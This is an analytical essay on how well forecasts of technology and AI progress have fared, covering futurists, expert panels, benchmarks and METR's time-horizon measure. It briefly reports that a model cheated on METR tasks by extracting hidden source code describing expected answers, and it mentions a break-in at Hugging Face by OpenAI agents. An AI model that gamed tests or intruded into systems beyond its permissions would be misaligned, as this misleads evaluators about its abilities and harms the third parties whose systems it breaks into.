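In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) tried not to select forecasters for having been right. He asked Arb, a small research firm, to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb spent about eight weeks on this. Karnofsky concluded that the writers did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might be expected to do at some random task.

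The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher when he checked predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon's at 10 per cent. An article had put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 86 per cent, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as nearly correct. Luu graded the list of predictions the article cited and got 7 per cent.

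The gap between 86 and 7 per cent suggests that results depend heavily on who marks the predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model use Arb's rules to mark predictions from one Asimov article. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out, and the model was generally stricter.

Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by assuming that exponential growth would continue in almost every field. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. According to Luu, the actual rise in the United States was about 0.2 years annually. Numerical forecasts may be more accurate on average, but not when they rely on overstated figures.

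Luu had to rely on his memory to find people with good records, and he admits this could have biased the comparison. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100 per cent by betting against other people's bold predictions and making very cautious ones himself. Caplan's record counts in favour of scepticism, since most dramatic events do not happen in any given year. But a forecaster can win nearly every such bet and still miss the event that matters most.

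### How wide an honest forecast should be

Many predicted technologies have not arrived, and those that have came early about as often as late, so the wider record does not show that sceptics are usually wrong. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on one reader's impressions of many old predictions, suggests that conventional opinion badly underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge this better but expect it too soon. If so, sceptics would do better to predict that a technology will arrive later than expected than to predict that it will never arrive.

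Mullins's results also suggest roughly how much uncertainty to attach to a predicted date. Only 37 per cent of the technology forecasts in the study came true within a margin of 30 per cent either way. For a forecast that advanced AI will arrive in 20 years, that margin runs from 14 to 26 years from now. If errors followed a bell curve centred on the predicted date, a range with an 80 per cent chance of being right would need a margin of about 80 per cent, so it would run from 4 to 36 years from now.

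This calculation assumes that AI is a typical technology and that the errors in one study are a fair guide. A bell curve also gives too little probability to technologies that never arrive, so the upper end of the interval should probably be later, or have no limit. Still, a sceptic who expects advanced AI in 50 years can apply the same margin, which gives an interval of 10 to 90 years and about a one in ten chance that it will arrive within ten years.

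## How have predictions of AI's limits and breakthroughs fared?

AI researchers and their critics have been making predictions with specific dates since the 1950s. The best-known ones show what kinds of mistake each side makes, though they are not a fair sample. Since 2022, several groups have scored large sets of forecasts that nobody picked with hindsight.

### Promises of machines that do the whole job

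In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. By 1985 companies were selling programs that followed hand-written rules in a few narrow fields, but no machine could do an ordinary office job. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

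Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake about radiology. He told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better". (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.) Gary Marcus quoted these words at the start of *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), and observed that six years later AI had not replaced a single radiologist. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton conceded that he had been wrong about the timing, though not about the direction.

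He was partly right about the images. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, published in 2023, radiologists using AI found at least as many cancers as those without it and did 44 per cent less reading. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

Driverless cars have followed a similar course. In August 2016 Ford promised a fully driverless car in commercial ride-hailing by 2021, and in 2022 it gave up on the company developing the technology. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". Tesla opened a small service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, formerly Google's driverless-car project, opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was selling more than 200,000 rides a week. So the cars arrived roughly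 when promised, but only in a few cities.

More recent predictions of breakthroughs have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts with verdicts, rates Musk's 2024 statement that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" as "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, and it did not.

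### Claims about what machines could not do

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the New York Times that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take "maybe ten years", but it took less than two. Yet the programs had a weakness that nobody had noticed. In 2023 an amateur beat a top program in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that researchers had found with a separate program.

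The conference panellists whom Yudkowsky challenged did better, probably because he made them name a task and a date. When their two-year forecasts expired, around the start of 2019, robots still could not unload a dishwasher without breaking things. The best programs still resolved the ambiguous pronouns in Winograd schemas only close to 70 per cent of the time, and one panellist had predicted that they would not reach 80. But programs reached 90 per cent before the end of that year, so anyone who had concluded from that forecast that machines were decades from handling such sentences would soon have been wrong.

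In January 2022, Yann LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Everyone knows this, but he believed that no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

LeCun's general claim, that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text", has lasted longer. He based it on a comparison of visual data with text. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he assumed that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that would take 170,000 years to read. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes another version,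 in which he assumed one megabyte a second and got about 10¹⁴ bytes.

The two estimates differ tenfold, and neither shows how much of what a child sees is necessary for intelligence. LeCun may still be right, since nobody has built human-level AI by any method. But developers now also train models on images and by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful attempts, so his claim about text alone may never be properly tested.

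Marcus's 2022 essay also combined a claim about the near future with one about the long run. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than any model available when he wrote. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling (making models larger and training them on more data) would not lead to AGI. That question is still unresolved. He can point out that models still invent facts, and that recent progress has depended on reinforcement learning as well as size.

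He had more trouble with lists of failures. In January 2020 he published simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. For instance, when one trophy was added to two on a table, the model gave the total as five. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes the cycle that such lists produce. A larger model gets most of the questions right, then critics find slightly harder ones that it fails and say that those need true intelligence. Critics have reason to keep looking, because a model that passes every published example may still have the fault that the examples were meant to expose. But after a few rounds, a new list of failures is poor evidence that the next model will fail too.

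### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

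Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI. On three tests, experts had put the chance of the scores that models later achieved at 21 per cent for mathematics, 25 per cent for general knowledge and 44 per cent for reading. Superforecasters had put it at 9, 7 and 20 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

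A forecaster who gave an event a 2.3 per cent chance is not proved wrong when it happens, because such events should happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of error, but weaker than four independent misses would be, because the same general progress lay behind all four. The participants were too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the misses did not simply reflect pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

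Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI tests, assuming no change would have produced poor forecasts.

The organisers also found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Sceptics who underestimated the mathematics scores have lost some credibility in predicting such scores, but the tournament gives little reason to think their views on extinction are worse than other people's.

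### A panel that keeps updating

In June 2025 the same institute began regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that respondents expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. For example, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. The Next Web reported on a larger batch of results from the same model in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), and noted OpenAI's warning that those without computer-checkable proofs could contain errors. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes result as a solution, the experts will have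 been much too cautious.

In late 2025, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast how AI models would score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

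The experts did underestimate progress, but by less than the dates suggest. The result looks like five years' progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models combined. The organisers add that the problems change over time and that later scores could be lower.

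The next comparison used a broader measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

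In the same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The panel's near-term forecasts have proved too slow, which is a reason to move the dates earlier but doesn't show by how much. Someone can underestimate how fast models will improve at programming and still be right that AI won't be able to do other work for decades.

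The meaning of a forecast also depends on what the panel was asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises a widely quoted figure, a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario as the best description at the end of 2030. A forecaster who was certain that 23 per cent would choose it would answer 23, even though she saw no chance that most panellists would call progress rapid. The answers therefore do not give the probability that the institute reported.

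### Forecasts by people who expect AGI soon

A different group predicted AI's progress in 2025 much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions from 421 people surveyed around the start of that year. Most had worked on AI or studied it, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
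|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
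| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. They missed by far more on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. If they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and applied the growth that many of them expected, they would still have forecast at most about $19 billion.

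Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the models' scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines sooner. The two groups can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about what they mean, so someone who doubts that human-level machines will arrive soon can still accept that the models are improving quickly.

### A scenario graded by its authors

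In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI goes from clumsy assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story included many measurable predictions, which its authors graded ten months later in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. At that rate, an event the story places twelve months after publication would happen after about eighteen and a half months.

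The individual results varied a good deal:

- The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified reaching 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than in the story.
- Coding assistants became widely used and general-purpose ones struggled to find users, as predicted.

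Time horizons on coding tasks advanced at almost exactly the pace predicted by the forecast's underlying model, but at 66 per cent of the pace in the published graph, because the graph contained an error. Some of the verbal predictions were easy or vague. One reader objected that the forecast gave no threshold for how often models would have to change to count as "frequently updated".

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that programming by AI agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous few months. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again and put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. Comparing this with the earlier figure may overstate how much progress sped up, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025. The group also listed clear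 misses: polls showed no rise in public concern, and the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, according to its authors' own assessment. But it was among the most aggressive forecasts published, and progress at three-quarters of its pace is a much bigger surprise for people who expected AI to stall in 2025 than for its authors. Its most important claims, about what happens once AI can automate its own development, have not yet been tested.

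Other optimists have mixed records. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks this prediction wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open. Since 2018, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

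### A bet on ten tasks

On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a public test. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-programmer. The hardest are producing a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human help.

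If Brundage wins the bet, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even on money alone. In January 2025, the 54 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance.

The bet is fairer than most arguments about AI because both men agreed in advance on what would count. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has attempted it. They also excluded physical work, so the result will not depend on progress in robotics.

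Still, a win for Marcus might be weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems. Even if AI manages the seven easier tasks, Brundage needs one of the three prize-worthy achievements to reach eight. AI could fail at all three and still be able to do most professional work or cause a great deal of damage.

### How long hard tests last

Researchers keep writing harder tests because models outgrow the old ones. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors noted in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models were scoring above 90 per cent on popular tests, so these tests could no longer tell the models apart. Models have quickly outgrown several tests that their designers intended to last.

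ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, appeared in March 2025, when the best systems scored in single figures. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, followed that July. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It uses small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games.

| Test | Best score at release | Later score | Time between |
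|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 10% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months |

Google reported the ARC-AGI-2 figure for its Gemini 3 Deep Think system, which does extra computation on each puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set both later records.

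The FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after a review found errors in 42 per cent of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test exhausted.

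A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the software that connects the model to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Only the lower score is comparable with other models' scores, but even that score shows that the March results were not a lasting limit.

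### What a beaten test measures

A model's success on a hard test may show that the task needed less general ability than people thought, as Deep Blue's success did with chess. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed Winograd schemas in 2011 because he believed that programs could not solve them with simple tricks. In 2019 programs scored above 90 per cent on them but still made elementary mistakes about the everyday world. An amateur's wins against a Go program also showed that a program could beat champions without having mastered every position.

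A faulty test can also hold scores down. In its review of the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores on SWE-bench Verified had stopped near 81 per cent, when forecasters expected 88. It doubted that faulty questions were the reason, because other studies had suggested that only 5 to 10 per cent of them were flawed. Soon afterwards OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of those rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the test, so a programmer who hadn't seen the answers might not score much above 84 per cent. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which would push their scores up. Forecasters who said 88 per cent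 may have judged the models correctly but failed to allow for the test's faults.

Tests also favour work that is easy to mark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even a test as careful as GDPval is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do people's jobs. OpenAI built GDPval from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts. But jobs also involve interruptions, unclear instructions and colleagues who need persuading, and tests usually leave these out.

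These faults make any single result doubtful. But models have improved on both old and new tests, in mathematics, programming, computer security and unfamiliar games, and leaked questions or shortcuts can hardly explain all of these gains.

### Why "cannot" fails early and "everywhere" comes late

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks people who expect AGI soon have been right about how quickly models become impressive, while people who expect it late have been right about how quickly models become useful. Most of the cases above fit this. AI succeeded at Go, the Olympiad and the programming tests sooner than informed people expected, but radiologists are still at work and most taxis still have drivers.

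Part of the reason is that the two kinds of prediction set different standards. One laboratory can refute the claim that AI cannot do something by building a system that does it once, however expensive. A promise that AI will take over a profession comes true only if the AI works reliably and cheaply, regulators allow it and customers want it. Suppose a system gets each step of a job right 95 per cent of the time. It will score well on a test of single steps, but it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent a step, that rises to 82 per cent.

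AI companies' revenue is the main exception, since even enthusiasts expected only about half of what the companies were earning by the end of 2025. But customers may be paying for help with a job rather than a replacement for the person doing it. As with older technologies, hardly anyone has collected the "cannot" claims that came true, and the panellists' two are on record only because Yudkowsky wrote them down.

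This record therefore supports sceptics' predictions of slow adoption better than their predictions that models will still be unable to do a specific task in a few years. But slow adoption delays only the dangers that come from wide use. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not depend on customers adopting them.

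## If current AI is overrated, how much later would advanced AI arrive?

If AI models can manage only tasks a tenth as long as their test results suggest, advanced AI would arrive later than those results imply. At the rates of improvement testers have measured, the delay would be one to two years. It could be much longer if the models are improving more slowly than measured.

### How METR measures time horizons

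METR's time horizon, which the expert panel tried to forecast, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers pay professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and average the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

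p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish much sooner, so the horizon is not how long a model can work unattended. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

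| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

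The first four rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) recalculated its results with a larger set of 228 tasks. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

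METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It used estimates for the rest, which it thinks are usually within a factor of four of the true time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

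The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. However, METR may have hired more capable people for its harder tasks, which would change the slope, and the analysis could not rule this out.

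### What a sceptic can subtract

The discount for reliability is the easiest to calculate. A 50 per cent success rate may be good enough when somebody can quickly check the work, but few employers would accept it otherwise. Setting the success rate p to 0.8 in METR's curve gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, t is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon. At a 90 per cent success rate, t is about 18 minutes.

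Measurement errors justify a smaller discount. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR, however, that it had not trained the model on those tasks. The longest recorded task times also probably include many overestimates. After allowing for both problems, METR gets about 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

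Models can also raise their scores by exploiting faults in a test, which METR calls cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives the estimate of 11.3 hours in the table. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

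A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary ones: a computer can score every answer, no task involves other agents, and few tasks include penalties for mistakes or require care with a limited resource. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) adds that workplace tasks depend on one another and that their goals may change along the way. METR accepts much of this and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

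In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, but the best recent models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

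METR has also studied how much AI helps people at work. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well, using AI for only some of the tasks. They believed that AI had made them faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats this result. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that users can misjudge how much AI helps them. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that it was still studying how success on tests translates into real-world effects. The same month, it published an analysis of 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with a programming agent, which explored whether such records could put an upper limit on productivity gains.

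The largest reduction in estimates of current AI's abilities comes from research by OpenAI and Google, which have published how often their agents complete tasks of different lengths for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents complete tasks 80 per cent of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

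Part of that gap exists because people measure tasks differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times as fast. A job that METR would count as ten hours could therefore count as one hour inside OpenAI. Even after accounting for this, a large gap remains. A sceptic who starts from a 50 per cent test horizon but wants 80 per cent reliability at real work could multiply the reliability factor of 10 by Naam's 33 and get a discount of 330.

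### From a discount to a delay

Let H be the best measured horizon today and D the number of months it takes to double. After t months the measured horizon is H × 2^(t/D). If real ability is lower by a constant factor k, the real horizon is (H/k) × 2^(t/D). To find when it reaches some length L, set the two equal and solve for t:

t = D × log₂(L/H) + D × log₂(k)

The first term is the wait if the tests were accurate, and the second is the delay the discount adds. For k = 10, log₂(k) is about 3.3, so real ability is about 3.3 doublings behind the test results. The delay is the same for any length L.

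| Real horizon is shorter by a factor of | Delay if D is 4 months | Delay if D is 7 months | Delay if D is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months | 80 months |
| 330 | 33 months | 59 months | 100 months |

Even if tests exaggerate current AI's abilities a hundredfold, which is a very strong claim, advanced AI would arrive little more than two years later at the recent pace of progress. Naam also notes that under exponential growth a hundredfold difference is "only 7 doublings". But he expects a long wait, mainly because he thinks ability at real work is growing more slowly than the test results.

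### Doubting the pace

If the tests are accurate and the current horizon is 12 hours, it must grow 167-fold, or double 7.4 times, to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work. That would take about 30 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, 52 months if it doubles every 7, and 89 months if it doubles every 12. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028, mid-2030 or mid-2033, respectively.

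Changing the doubling time from 4 months to 12 adds 59 months, more than twice the delay from a hundredfold discount at the faster pace. A sceptic who accepts both the discount and the slower pace would expect to wait 14 years, until 2040. The calculation uses 2,000 hours, or a year's programming, as its milestone, but this doesn't define advanced AI, because a system that reaches it might not match people at most other intellectual work.

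The best evidence about the pace at real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update the company published in November 2026. These are the company's own estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents completed the longer tasks more often in October than they had completed the shorter ones in March. So the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least for success rates of around 23 to 35 per cent. This is slower than the fastest trend on METR's tests but at least as fast as the long-run trend.

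Progress looks much slower at higher success rates. If we fit METR's curve to the two figures for each month, placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of five months. But the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of 19 months. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. This calculation is rough, since two points determine the curve completely and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside them. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

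On METR's tests, by contrast, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in the horizons for other kinds of work, including driving and using a desktop computer. The horizons themselves were very different, as one would expect if the discount varied between kinds of work but stayed roughly constant over time.

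A statistical objection is that successive doublings of the time horizon are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 came from models passing through this easier range. But the best models were past it by early 2025, and the measured horizon then rose about twelvefold in a year. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, implies a fivefold rise.

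### Why growth may slow

Growth so far has depended on spending that cannot keep multiplying forever. If a developer spends $1 billion on training a model this year and triples its spending every year, it will be spending $243 billion a year in five years. New data centres also need electricity, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that developers cannot repeat some of the recent gains cheaply. They could increase reinforcement learning many times over while it was a small part of the cost of training. If it takes 1 per cent of the budget, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Other gains have come from letting models do more computation on each problem, which adds to the cost every time the model is used.

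Those running costs are already high. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. If longer tasks keep needing more computation, a model might be able to do a year's work and still cost more than the person it would replace.

Suitable training data may run short as well. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where people may disagree about what counts as success or have to wait months to learn whether the work succeeded. Progress could stay fast on METR's original tasks while slowing down on this kind of work.

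### Why it may not

AI could offset these limits by speeding up AI research. The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic combines its models' test scores into an index, and METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that most of the acceleration by October 2026 probably came from Anthropic's use of AI. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of seven months would fall to less than four.

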